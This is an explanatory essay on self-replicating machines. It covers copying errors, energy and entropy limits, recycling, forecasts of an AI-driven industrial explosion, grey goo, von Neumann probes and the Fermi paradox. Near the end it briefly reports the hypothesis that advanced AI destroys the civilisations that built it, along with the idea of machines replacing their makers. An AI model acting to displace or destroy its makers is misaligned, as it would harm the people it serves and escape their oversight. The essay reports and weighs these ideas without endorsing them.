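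The three-plate method takes its standard from geometry, so the flatness of the new plates does not depend on the flatness of any older tool. Other standards are also independent of older tools. The angles around a circle always add up to 360 degrees, which makes it possible to detect errors in a dividing wheel. A given kind of atom emits light of the same wavelengths in every generation, so a machine with a suitable lamp or laser can measure length without copying its parent's ruler.

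The history of machine tools shows that errors don't have to grow from one generation of tools to the next. In the 1770s John Wilkinson bored cylinders for James Watt's steam engines with errors of around a millimetre, which was excellent work at the time. Ordinary machine tools now work to about a hundredth of a millimetre, and they all descend from cruder tools. But people did the measuring and scraping for most of that history, and a self-replicating factory would have to do it unaided.

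Chirikjian suggests using symmetry as an error check. If a factory makes a casting from a mould, then a new mould from the casting, and so on, each step adds random flaws. In a wheel with 12 spokes that are meant to be identical, these flaws vary from spoke to spoke, so the factory can measure all 12, average them, and correct each spoke to match. This reduces random error by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12. The method fails when an error affects every spoke equally. Metal shrinks as it cools, for example, and if each generation of castings came out 1 per cent smaller, the tenth would be nearly 10 per cent too small and still perfectly symmetrical. The factory would need an outside standard of length to detect the shrinkage.

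Chirikjian nevertheless thinks that compounding errors would almost always make artificial replicators work less well over the generations, whatever correction they used, but he doesn't derive this. It is plausible for moulds copied from castings, but much less so for tools that each generation checks against geometric or optical standards. He also points out that a line that eventually dies out could still be very useful to a space project if it first multiplied the original equipment 10 to 100 times. At one doubling per generation, that would take only four to seven generations.

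The Ceres paper concludes more broadly that with finite resources and finite lifespans, the best probe design always leads to runaway errors and breakdown, which it offers as an explanation for the absence of alien probes in our solar system. The argument depends on what "best" means. Accuracy takes time and material, so a designer who wants as many probes as possible within ten generations may well accept errors that would ruin the hundredth, while one who wants the line to last would treat that breakdown as a failure and put more time and material into better measurement.

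### How much energy does a copy need?

A factory can spend on copying only the power it has left after running and repairing itself. This sets a minimum copying time:

minimum copying time = energy needed to build a copy ÷ surplus power

Suppose a 100-tonne factory, the mass of NASA's lunar seed, needs 100 megajoules per kilogram to build. That figure is a guess at an average: steel takes roughly 20, aluminium from ore around 200, and chips far more. A copy would then need 10 trillion joules. If the factory generates 1.7 megawatts and uses 0.7 to keep running, the remaining megawatt supplies that energy in about 116 days. If it uses 1.6 megawatts, the copy takes more than three years. The NASA team allowed a full working year to make 100 tonnes of components, so in the first case energy would not limit the pace of copying.

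The power supply also has to reproduce itself. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. Recent estimates for complete silicon solar power systems on Earth mostly range from 6 to 18 months, depending largely on how sunny the site is, and panels typically last 25 to 30 years. With a payback time of one year and a life of 25 years, a panel generates enough energy to make 25 new panels.

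The panels also have to supply the energy to build everything else in the factory. If the whole factory takes ten times as much energy to build as its panels do, the panels can supply enough for at most 2.5 copies in their lifetime. If running and repairing the factory then takes more than 60 per cent of their output, not enough remains for even one copy. A factory with reasonably efficient machines would probably have enough energy left to copy itself, but one with crude solar cells that last five years would not.

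The published payback times are also slightly too short for this purpose. They usually count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity, and that fuel contains two or three times as much energy as the electricity. A factory that ran entirely on its own panels would save no fuel elsewhere, and would have to heat its furnaces with electricity as well. The figures also describe panels made by an enormous industry with efficient equipment, and a small factory could hardly match that efficiency.

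### Does the second law of thermodynamics limit replication?

The second law says that total entropy, a measure of disorder, cannot decrease. A machine that assembles ordered parts from disordered material must therefore increase disorder elsewhere, usually by giving off heat. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, tried to calculate how much. His result applies to a replicator in surroundings at a steady temperature:

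entropy produced per copy ≥ ln (g ÷ δ)

Here g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a new copy falls apart into exactly the materials it came from. The formula gives entropy in natural units, each worth about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A process that almost never runs backwards has to produce more entropy than one that often does, so faster copying and greater durability both raise the minimum, but only logarithmically. A replicator that copies itself a thousand times faster has to produce only about 7 more units of entropy per copy.

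England applied the idea to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which divides in about 20 minutes. The reverse process would turn one of the two new cells back into food. He could not calculate the probability of this, but argued that it must be less likely than all of the cell's roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links in its proteins, breaking spontaneously. One such bond takes about 600 years to break by itself. From this he estimated that division must release at least about 42 units of heat per bond. The measured value is about 220, less than six times the minimum, which England found remarkably efficient for an organism that has to do much more than divide.

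He also concluded, from calculations for a self-copying RNA molecule, that a fragile replicator may be able to grow where a durable one cannot. The RNA must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole when it copies itself, and experiments suggest that it releases about 10. A DNA version would last millions of times longer in water, but it would have to release at least 16, which is more than the same reaction could supply.

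Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's underlying relation by a different method and considered its physical principles credible. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, also accepts the general framework but argues that it doesn't limit how fast replicators grow or die. England's formula requires each copy to turn back into its original ingredients at a fixed rate. Extending it to a population of n replicators adds a term, ln n, which increases without limit as the population grows. Every copy would then have to produce infinite entropy, so no real replicator can grow and decay as the formula assumes.

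When real bacteria die, they leave dead cells behind rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. Kolchinsky puts their death rate at about 5 in 10,000 per generation. With that rate in place of δ, the formula gives a minimum of only 7.6 units of entropy per division, less than the cell produces by splitting one molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. A dividing cell actually produces about 330 billion units. Kolchinsky concludes that copying and dying are separate processes, and that no universal law connects their rates to the heat produced. This objection seems right, so England's comparison for *E. coli* estimates how irreversible cell division is but doesn't limit how fast bacteria can divide.

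For machines, the dispute makes little practical difference. A factory that copies itself once a year and breaks down after 20 years would need to produce ln 20, or about 3 units, which is around 10⁻²⁰ joules. England's own definition of decay gives a much higher minimum, because a factory is far less likely to turn back into ore than to break down. As a crude comparison, 42 units for every atom in a kilogram of iron is about 2 megajoules. But separating that iron from its oxide chemically takes about 7 megajoules, and steelworks use around 20. England expected the speed of particular reactions to limit bacteria far more than his bound does, and the speed of furnaces and cutting tools will do the same for factories.

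The Centauri Dreams article calls both the ageing of materials and the difficulty of making every part "at root, thermodynamic limits". This is only loosely true. The second law of thermodynamics explains why parts deteriorate, but a factory with a steady supply of energy and materials can keep replacing them without violating that law. Whether it can replace them fast enough is an engineering question.

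### Ore, scrap and dead machines

Even a population of machines that never grows needs new material to replace those that wear out. Miners tend to take the richest ore first, and the average copper content of ore has fallen from around 2 per cent in the early twentieth century to about 0.6 per cent today. Miners now have to dig and crush about 170 kilograms of ore to get a kilogram of copper, up from 50, even if they lose none of the metal. Part of this decline happened because better methods made poorer ore worth mining, so it overstates how scarce copper has become. But a self-replicating factory would still need more energy and time to make each copy from poorer ore.

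Designs that use only common elements largely avoid this problem on the Moon, where one patch of ordinary soil is much like the next.

Recycling reduces the need for mining, but small losses add up over the generations, and mining has to replace them. If each generation recovers 90 per cent of the material in the previous one, about 35 per cent of the original stock is left after ten generations and only half a per cent after fifty. At 99 per cent recovery, about 60 per cent is left after fifty.

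Impurities also build up. When steelmakers melt scrap that contains copper wire, the copper stays in the steel and can make it crack during hot rolling. They can't remove it cheaply, so they dilute the scrap with fresh iron or sort it more carefully. A replicating factory would do better to take old machines apart before melting them, which means designing them to come apart easily. Robots at Columbia University can already take working parts from one another, largely because all the parts are alike.

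Without recycling, worn-out machines would soon outnumber working ones. A steady population of 1,000 factories that each last 20 years would leave 50,000 worn-out factories after a thousand years. Failed copies, mining waste and used chemicals would take up more space. On the Moon, the factories could spread to fresh ground for a long time, but each new site would be further from the working machines and their supplies of spare parts.

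The biosphere has kept going for more than three billion years by using energy from sunlight and recycling nearly all its materials. Plants and plankton turn roughly 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year into living matter, and the atmosphere holds less than 900 billion. If animals, fungi and microbes did not return the carbon, the atmosphere's supply would run out in less than ten years, not counting any carbon the oceans released. The recyclers are mostly different organisms from the ones that captured the carbon, and they can use dead matter because all known life shares the same basic chemistry.

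A finite stock of material can support an immense number of generations if it is recycled, but no organism breaks down discarded machine parts such as gearboxes. Even the biosphere recycles incompletely. Some carbon and phosphorus end up buried in sediment until volcanoes, erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust bring them back. The Moon has no active equivalent of these processes, so machines there would have to dig up their own buried waste.

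Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, list what artificial life would need to be sustainable, including robustness, autonomy, energy efficiency, recycling of materials, self-repair, adaptation, self-replication and evolution. They say living systems have all of these properties and traditional technologies lack them. They also want artificial organisms to operate for long periods, possibly over many generations, and to be degradable so that they do no further damage to their surroundings.

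Gershenson and Čejková give no figures for how efficient or degradable such systems should be, and some of the requirements conflict. It is hard, for instance, to make a metal machine both durable and degradable. They expect more from chemical artificial life than from robots or software, mainly because they suspect that formal systems, such as computer programs, have inherent limits. Chemical systems might also be easier to recycle, since a droplet or an artificial cell can break down into molecules that others can use. A population of steel machines would need other machines to dismantle the broken ones, and the dismantling machines would wear out too.

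## How fast and how far could self-replicating machines spread?

If machines leave, on average, more than one working successor each, their population grows. In the simplest case it doubles at regular intervals:

number of machines = starting number × 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time)

If the number of factories doubles every year, one factory becomes 1,024 in ten years and about a million in twenty. Economists more often give a continuous growth rate, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. For instance, an economy growing at 0.35 a year doubles about every two years.

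### How a shortage ends the doubling

The formula assumes that every machine can get what it needs. Suppose a 100-tonne factory copies itself once a year but has to import 4 per cent of its mass as vitamin parts. Each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. If suppliers can deliver 40 tonnes a year, at most ten copies can be built each year, however many factories there are.

| Year | Factories with unlimited imports | Factories with 40 tonnes of imports a year |
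|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 176 |

The population doubles until there are 16 factories and then grows by only ten a year. Saving the unused parts from the early years would delay this slowdown by about two years. Wear eventually stops the growth. If each factory lasts 20 years, the population levels off at about 200, when the ten factories built each year only replace the ten that fail.

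Improving closure so that a factory imports 2 per cent of its mass instead of 4 allows only one more doubling before imports run short. Doubling can continue after that only if the supply of imports grows as fast as the number of factories, or if the factories need no imports. The same arithmetic applies to copper, electricity, building land and skilled technicians, and whichever runs short first limits the rate of growth.

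### Robot factories that build robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how fast such growth could be on Earth. They define an industrial explosion as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect the loop to start after AI has automated mental work, because physical tasks are more varied and data about them costs more to collect. Robots also take far longer to multiply than software does.

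At first, people would still do the physical work, with AI systems directing them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that software could advise them moment by moment, and people who had lost office jobs would move into manual ones. Davidson and Hadshar multiply gains of about two times from better workers, three times from better-run firms and two times from the additional workers to get roughly ten times today's physical output. The online summary of *The Industrial Explosion* puts this within a few years.

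Robots would then gradually replace the human workers until a network of factories could reproduce itself without people. Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it, and they estimate the doubling time at that point in two ways.

One way to estimate how fast machines could replicate is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much as they already had. Slow construction and labour costs lengthen this time, while running factories day and night and better management by AI shorten it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a year or less. However, the calculation counts only manufacturers' own buildings and equipment, and a growing industry also needs mines, power stations and roads.

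The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked around the clock as well as a very productive person might do six times as much work, worth $240,000. If the robot cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. But today's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that built the robot, and an industry that doubles every year has to keep building new factories quickly. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper mental labour lowers it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight, rightly, because a robot's work would be unlikely to keep earning human wages once robots were plentiful.

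Their main text therefore gives an initial doubling time of about a year, although one line in an appendix gives "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to become easier to make as factories gain experience. Judging from other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took three years, the next three would take a year and a half, and so on, so an endless series of doublings would fit into six years. Growth can't keep accelerating like this, so they use biology to guess the limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, probably with nanotechnology, meaning machines that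 build on a very small scale.

Flies and rats show that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but only on food that other organisms have made. Davidson and Hadshar support the figure by extending their learning curves to the largest robot population they think the Earth could power, which is about 100 trillion humanoids using 100 watts each, powered by 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. At that population, their middle assumption gives a doubling time of a few hours and their most favourable one gives less than a second, which suggests that the curves are unreliable so far beyond the data.

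### How fast could a whole economy double?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, counts the mines and power stations too. He assumes AI that can do all the mental work people do, but no other new technology. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Other tables list each industry's buildings and machines. From these he calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all its work and it reinvested everything it made. The mathematics for this also comes from von Neumann.

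Binder gives the details in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The table shows how the result changes as he adds costs and delays. The factories are assumed to run around the clock except for normal maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 10½ months |
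| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| The time it takes to build and install things | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Binder assumes a humanoid costs $30,000. If it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. At the 30 to 40 per cent efficiency that a UBTECH guide quoted for the Walker S2, it would take about four months. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy in the second row of the table would double in about a year and a half.

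Growth would start more slowly than this. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and machinery makes up only about 1 per cent of its output, compared with 17 per cent in the mix of output that would grow fastest. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He expects the number of robots to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

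A later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers factories designed for robots rather than people. They would need no offices or driver's cabs, and could use lighter machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again. A steel mill of 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which is a good trade if robots are cheap. Binder's central estimate with such changes is a doubling time of four to eight months. He is much more cautious about management than Davidson and Hadshar, and attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between plants to things that AI could plausibly improve.

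Delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose equipment produces twice its own value in new equipment each year. If the new equipment started work at once, the stock would double in about four months, but if it took six months to install, doubling would take seven. With that delay, making the equipment twice as productive would cut the doubling time only to about five months. Better management can't eliminate some delays, because furnace linings have to cure and concrete has to set.

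These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting that they compare factory output with factory cost, and both calculations rest on US economic data. Both also start with an entire industrial economy, which avoids the hardest problem of closure. A one-year doubling time for that economy does not mean that a 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon could copy itself in a year.

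The main assumption is that machines can do every necessary job. If they can, rapid growth follows fairly directly. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. According to a note introducing Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the tables describe factories with people working in them.

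### How many robots are there now?

Counterpoint Research put worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in 2025 at 16,000, according to Live in the Future's *The World Built 16,000 Humanoid Robots Last Year*. Bank of America's forecast of 18,000, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, was close. Output has since risen. UBTECH alone sold slightly more than 16,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, though most were small models that Counterpoint may not have counted in the same way.

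Longer-term forecasts differ enormously. Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* contrasts Goldman Sachs's pessimistic case of 700,000 robots a year by 2035 with Elon Musk's prediction of 10 billion humanoids in total by 2040. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine how quickly production of similar products grew, how long factories take to build and whether suppliers could keep up. They consider 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if robots become capable enough to cause a surge in demand.

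| Forecast | Increase over 2025 output | How often output would have to double |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, low case for 2035 | 44 times | Every 22 months |
| Denain and Rivière, surge in demand by 2030 | 310 to 940 times | Every 6 to 7 months |
| Musk, about a billion a year in the mid-2030s | 60,000 times | Every 7 to 8 months |

Output of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, humanoid output would reach between 200,000 and a million a year in 2030, so the higher figure depends on the surge. A surge is possible, since a robot that could do most manual jobs would be worth far more than today's robots. But rising output reflects how fast companies can expand a production line, so it doesn't show how fast robots can copy themselves.

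### What could hold growth back?

In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggests that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck because the industry is extremely complex and takes years to expand. Binder answers that chips account for a small share of the equipment an economy needs, so it could afford to expand chipmaking early. He concedes that he hasn't studied the matter in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables. This is a real weakness because the tables record costs, and a part that accounts for a thousandth of a robot's price can still stop production if only one company makes the machine that produces it.

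Magnets are a similar case. Robot joints need small, strong motors, which currently use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. To work at high temperatures, these magnets also need dysprosium or terbium, and Policy Gradients reports that countries outside China's sphere of influence produce negligible amounts of either. Engineers can design motors without them, but such motors are usually heavier or weaker, so the shortage looks more likely to delay growth than prevent it.

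Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials in general would limit growth, since past economies have found substitutes and better ways to mine. Binder agrees, except about oil, which would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would slow growth, making doubling times closer to two years than one. The largest robot population that Davidson and Hadshar imagine would use about 500 times as much power as humanity does today, so energy would limit growth in the long run even if it did not in the first decade.

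Some jobs may prove impossible to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. These remaining tasks act like vitamin parts, allowing doubling for a while and then stopping it. Binder expects someone to automate them by then. He also assumes that displaced workers could do the remaining jobs, which is doubtful if those jobs take ten years to learn.

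Growth also requires demand for the output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks who would buy a car every other day, and other readers answer that military rivalry or grand ideological projects have no natural limit. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb three or four doublings. Further growth would require people to want much more than wealthy Americans now have, or governments, companies or machines to pursue growth for other reasons. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double in about 20 months.

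Binder thinks a government ban on self-replicating machines would fail, because robots would make any country that allowed them far richer and more powerful than its neighbours, and an automated industry could grow almost anywhere. Competition is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but "almost anywhere" is an overstatement while a few countries control the best chipmaking machines and most of the heavy rare earths. Those countries could slow the others down considerably if they agreed to, at least until someone built a rival supply chain.

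### Grey goo

The best-known fear about runaway replication is grey goo, a mass of self-replicating machines, each too small to see. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be over 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler noted that they would run out of chemicals first.

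In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Freitas estimated how fast self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere. Converting living matter into machines releases heat, which he assumed to be about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would warm it more and be easier to detect. The heat would alert people, but they would still need a way to destroy the replicators.

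By 2004 Drexler had come to regret the term "gray goo". In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A fixed factory that runs on prepared chemicals and outside instructions would be easier to build and more efficient. Accidental runaway replication would be unlikely, because a machine that depends on special chemicals cannot run on leaves and soil. They worried more that people would deliberately use such factories to make weapons. Someone could also still design dangerous replicators on purpose.

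### Crossing the galaxy

Space holds far more material than Earth, but spread over enormous distances. A self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe, would fly to another star, mine an asteroid or moon, build a factory there and launch copies of itself to further stars. In a 1980 design by Freitas, each probe carries a 443-tonne seed factory that spends 500 years building up an industry before it launches any new probes.

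The probes would have to work without help from home, because a message would take years to arrive. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, distinguish a probe that follows a fixed programme and makes its own spare parts from one that can investigate unfamiliar surroundings and build replicas. They estimate that a spacecraft with about as much computing power as a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes if built in the 2050s. That estimate may be too high. An ordinary eight-chip server already has about 30 times the brain's computing power, according to the estimate used in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. However, estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of 10,000, and the probe would also need a power source and protection from radiation.

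The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. If probes hop from star to star, the crossing time is:

crossing time = number of hops × (travel time per hop + time to build the next probe)

The table assumes hops of 10 light-years and Freitas's 500 years of building at each stop.

| Speed of the probe | Travel time per hop | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of the speed of light | 100 years | 6 million years |
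| 1 per cent of the speed of light | 1,000 years | 15 million years |
| Voyager 1's speed, about 17 km per second | 176,000 years | 1.8 billion years |

All of these times are short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. If probes travelling at 10 per cent of light speed took 50 years instead of 500 to build copies, they would cross the galaxy in 1.5 million years rather than 6 million. At Voyager's speed, faster copying would make a negligible difference.

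Longer hops mean fewer generations of probes, but the parts must survive longer flights. With hops of 10 light-years, the probe that reaches the far side of the galaxy belongs to the ten-thousandth generation, so even a slow build-up of inherited errors could stop the spread long before then. Hops of 1,000 light-years would take only a hundred generations, but at 10 per cent of light speed each flight would last 10,000 years.

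Distance also ends exponential growth. The volume that probes can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year grows faster than this volume after about 300 years, and one that doubles every year does so after just over four years, about when the first probes could reach the nearest star. After that, most machines are surrounded by stars that other machines have already used, and only those at the edge can keep spreading.

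### If probes are possible, where are they?

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The question became known as the Fermi paradox. The galaxy is old enough for other civilisations to have filled it, yet nobody has found any sign of them. Self-replicating probes make this lack of evidence harder to explain, because a civilisation could explore the galaxy by building only the first probe and letting it copy itself.

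In *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler argued that any species able to communicate between the stars would soon be able to build self-replicating probes. He argued that these probes could explore or colonise the whole galaxy within 300 million years, even at speeds close to those of existing rockets. If such a species had existed, its probes would already be in our solar system. Because we see none, Tipler concluded that we are alone in the galaxy.

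His argument assumes that the probes would work over thousands of generations, that at least one civilisation would launch them, and that we could tell if they had come. Its main strength is that a single launch might be enough, so civilisations don't all have to behave alike. The last assumption is the weakest, because people have examined little of the solar system closely, and a dead machine the size of a lorry on an asteroid would be almost impossible to notice from Earth.

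Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that Tipler's probes would be far too dangerous to build. In Ellery's summary, the probes would consume the galaxy within about 150 generations, reach some 10^47 in number and then start consuming one another. Even at a kilogram each, that many probes would outweigh the galaxy tens of thousands of times, so the figure illustrates unchecked doubling, not a possible outcome. Sagan and Newman thought that sensible civilisations would refuse to build such machines and would destroy any that appeared. The galaxy could then hold many civilisations and no probes, but only if this policy succeeded everywhere for billions of years.

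Ellery rejects the premise that replicators cannot be stopped, since whole species of living replicators have died out. A designer could also give each line of probes a counter that ends copying after a set number of generations, much as ordinary human cells can divide only a limited number of times. But a limit strict enough to prevent a plague also limits exploration. Probes that moved 10 light-years per generation and stopped copying after 150 generations would get at most 1,500 light-years from home. And if the counter failed in one line, that line would have an advantage over the others.

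Other explanations rely on uneven settlement. In some models, colonies die out or stop sending ships, which leaves large empty regions, and the Earth may lie in one of them. Ellery objects that these models describe people who move because their worlds are crowded, whereas probes would search every system with enough raw material. He estimates that most stars in the galaxy's disc have enough metal. His objection addresses crowding as a motive but not the possibility that probes break down, although another line of probes could still reach a region that one line missed.

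Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg extended the problem to other galaxies in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). In their scenario, replicating machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm then powers the launch of probes directly to other galaxies, where each probe builds copies of itself. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the probes could eventually reach more than 4 billion galaxies, and launching them would use about six hours of the Sun's entire output.

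The energy figure is believable. Six hours of the Sun's total output, shared among 4 billion galaxies, gives each about 2 × 10²¹ joules, enough to accelerate more than three tonnes to that speed at perfect efficiency. It is far less certain that a probe could cross millions of light-years, slow down and still work. If it could, probes from millions of other galaxies might have had time to reach us, so an explanation for the silence would have to account for those galaxies as well as our own.

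Sandberg, Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that we should not be surprised to see no sign of other civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a series of best guesses, such as the share of planets where life begins. This hides how uncertain the guesses are. In one of their examples, a civilisation arises around a star only if nine conditions are met, each with a probability of one in ten. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 civilisations. If each probability could instead lie anywhere between zero and one in five, the average is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21 per cent, because a few low values can make the product very small.

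Real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how easily life begins. Using ranges based on the scientific literature, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found a chance of at least 53 per cent that we are alone in the galaxy, and at least 39 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe. The exact figures depend on the ranges they chose, but whatever the figures, we could plausibly be alone, so the absence of probes needs no special explanation.

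### Would most alien intelligence be artificial?

Steven Dick, a historian of science, suggested in 2003 that we may live in a "postbiological universe", in which most intelligence is artificial. He reasons from what he calls the Intelligence Principle, that a culture will improve its knowledge and intelligence if it can. Ellery cites an estimate that the typical civilisation is 1.7 billion years old. Humans have had computers for less than a century, so a culture that old would have had ample time to move from biological minds to manufactured ones. The astronomer Martin Rees also thinks any alien intelligence we detect is more likely to be artificial than biological.

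The argument works best as a conditional claim that if long-lived civilisations exist and keep improving their minds, biology would probably be a brief stage for them. No observation supports either condition, and some civilisations may have chosen to stop improving their minds. The estimated age also assumes that civilisations arose steadily and survived.

Ellery thinks that any alien contact inside our solar system would most likely be with a machine, but meeting one would not show that machines are in charge where it came from. Aliens who found Voyager 1 would be wrong to conclude that machines had replaced us.

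Researchers disagree about where artificial minds would live. Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury proposed the cold outer galaxy, where computers could run more efficiently. Ellery answers that a computer can radiate its heat into deep space from anywhere, and that the outer galaxy has less metal to build with.

### Searching closer to home

Most searches have looked at distant stars. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around a star, would absorb starlight and give off the energy as infrared radiation. Searches with two infrared space telescopes found no clear examples, but dust clouds look much the same. These searches look for very large projects, and a few probes that copied themselves and moved on would leave nothing so bright.

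Ellery therefore recommends looking in our own solar system. He expects asteroid mining by probes to be hard to distinguish from natural processes, and considers the Moon a better place for them to have worked. He argues that they could have powered themselves there with simple nuclear reactors built from lunar materials. His model is the Magnox, an early British reactor that runs on natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant. Fission produces neodymium and barium, so unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of these elements might reveal an ancient reactor.

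This proposal is useful because scientists can measure such ratios without guessing what the aliens wanted. They would still have to rule out natural causes, since fission occurred naturally in uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago. They would also have to sample the right place. The Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil from six sites, which leaves almost all of the Moon unsampled.

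Ellery also suggests that a probe might have left us a gift in exchange for the materials it took, and buried it with asteroid resources on the Moon so that only a technically advanced species would find it. He thinks a universal constructor would be an obvious gift. His suggestion assumes that aliens share a human idea of fair trade, and we could not tell from the absence of a gift whether probes had come.

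### What the silence tells us

If we see no alien probes, we should be less confident that self-replicating probes can work. Suppose, for example, that before looking we think there is an even chance that such probes can work, and an even chance that another civilisation in the galaxy would have launched them if it could. Suppose also that if both are true, there is only a 1 per cent chance that we would see no probes. Seeing none then lowers the probability that probes can work from 50 to about 34 per cent.

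If we instead put the chance of another civilisation at one in ten, as the work of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord might suggest, the probability falls only to 47 per cent. It also falls to 47 per cent if we keep the even chance of another civilisation but assume our searches would miss its probes four times in five. Both changes seem reasonable, so the silence is weak evidence against interstellar probes. It is even weaker evidence against self-replicating factories on Earth or the Moon, which don't have to survive a voyage between stars.

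The silence is also weak evidence about whether machines tend to replace their makers. Machines that replaced their makers but stayed on their home planet would be as quiet as biological people who did the same. Some writers have proposed that we see no other civilisations because advanced AI destroys them before they can spread to other planets. This explanation works only if the AI also stays at home or dies out, since an AI system that outlived its makers could launch probes as well as they could. Either might happen if the machines had depended on their makers to keep the factories running.

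## What advantages would silicon have over carbon?

Many people who expect machines to replace us believe silicon is a better material for minds than living cells. The best-known arguments come from short essays and public lectures, which contain few numbers.

### The case for silicon

Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of "wet" brains, and that we may already be close to those limits. He thinks silicon computers aren't limited in this way, and that machines would do better in space than in the biosphere because they would have more room to build. In his view, few people doubt that machines will surpass us, though they disagree about how soon.

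The philosopher Susan Schneider emphasised speed in a 2016 essay for Nautilus. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. An AI system can also run in several places at once, and people can back it up and modify it. The astronomer Avi Loeb also cites durability. He writes in *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, that AI systems could travel between the stars and even outlast them.

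Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, thinks the most important advantage of digital minds is that they can be copied. In the abstract for his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, he writes that they can survive the destruction of their hardware if someone has stored their weights, which are the strengths of their connections. Identical copies can also learn from different data and then share what they have learned by averaging their weights. Hinton thinks this makes them millions of times better than humans at sharing information.

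### Speed

The H100, a chip that many companies use for AI, runs at 1.83 gigahertz, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. That is about nine million times Schneider's figure for neurons. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) puts the average neuron's firing rate even lower, at 0.7 times a second.

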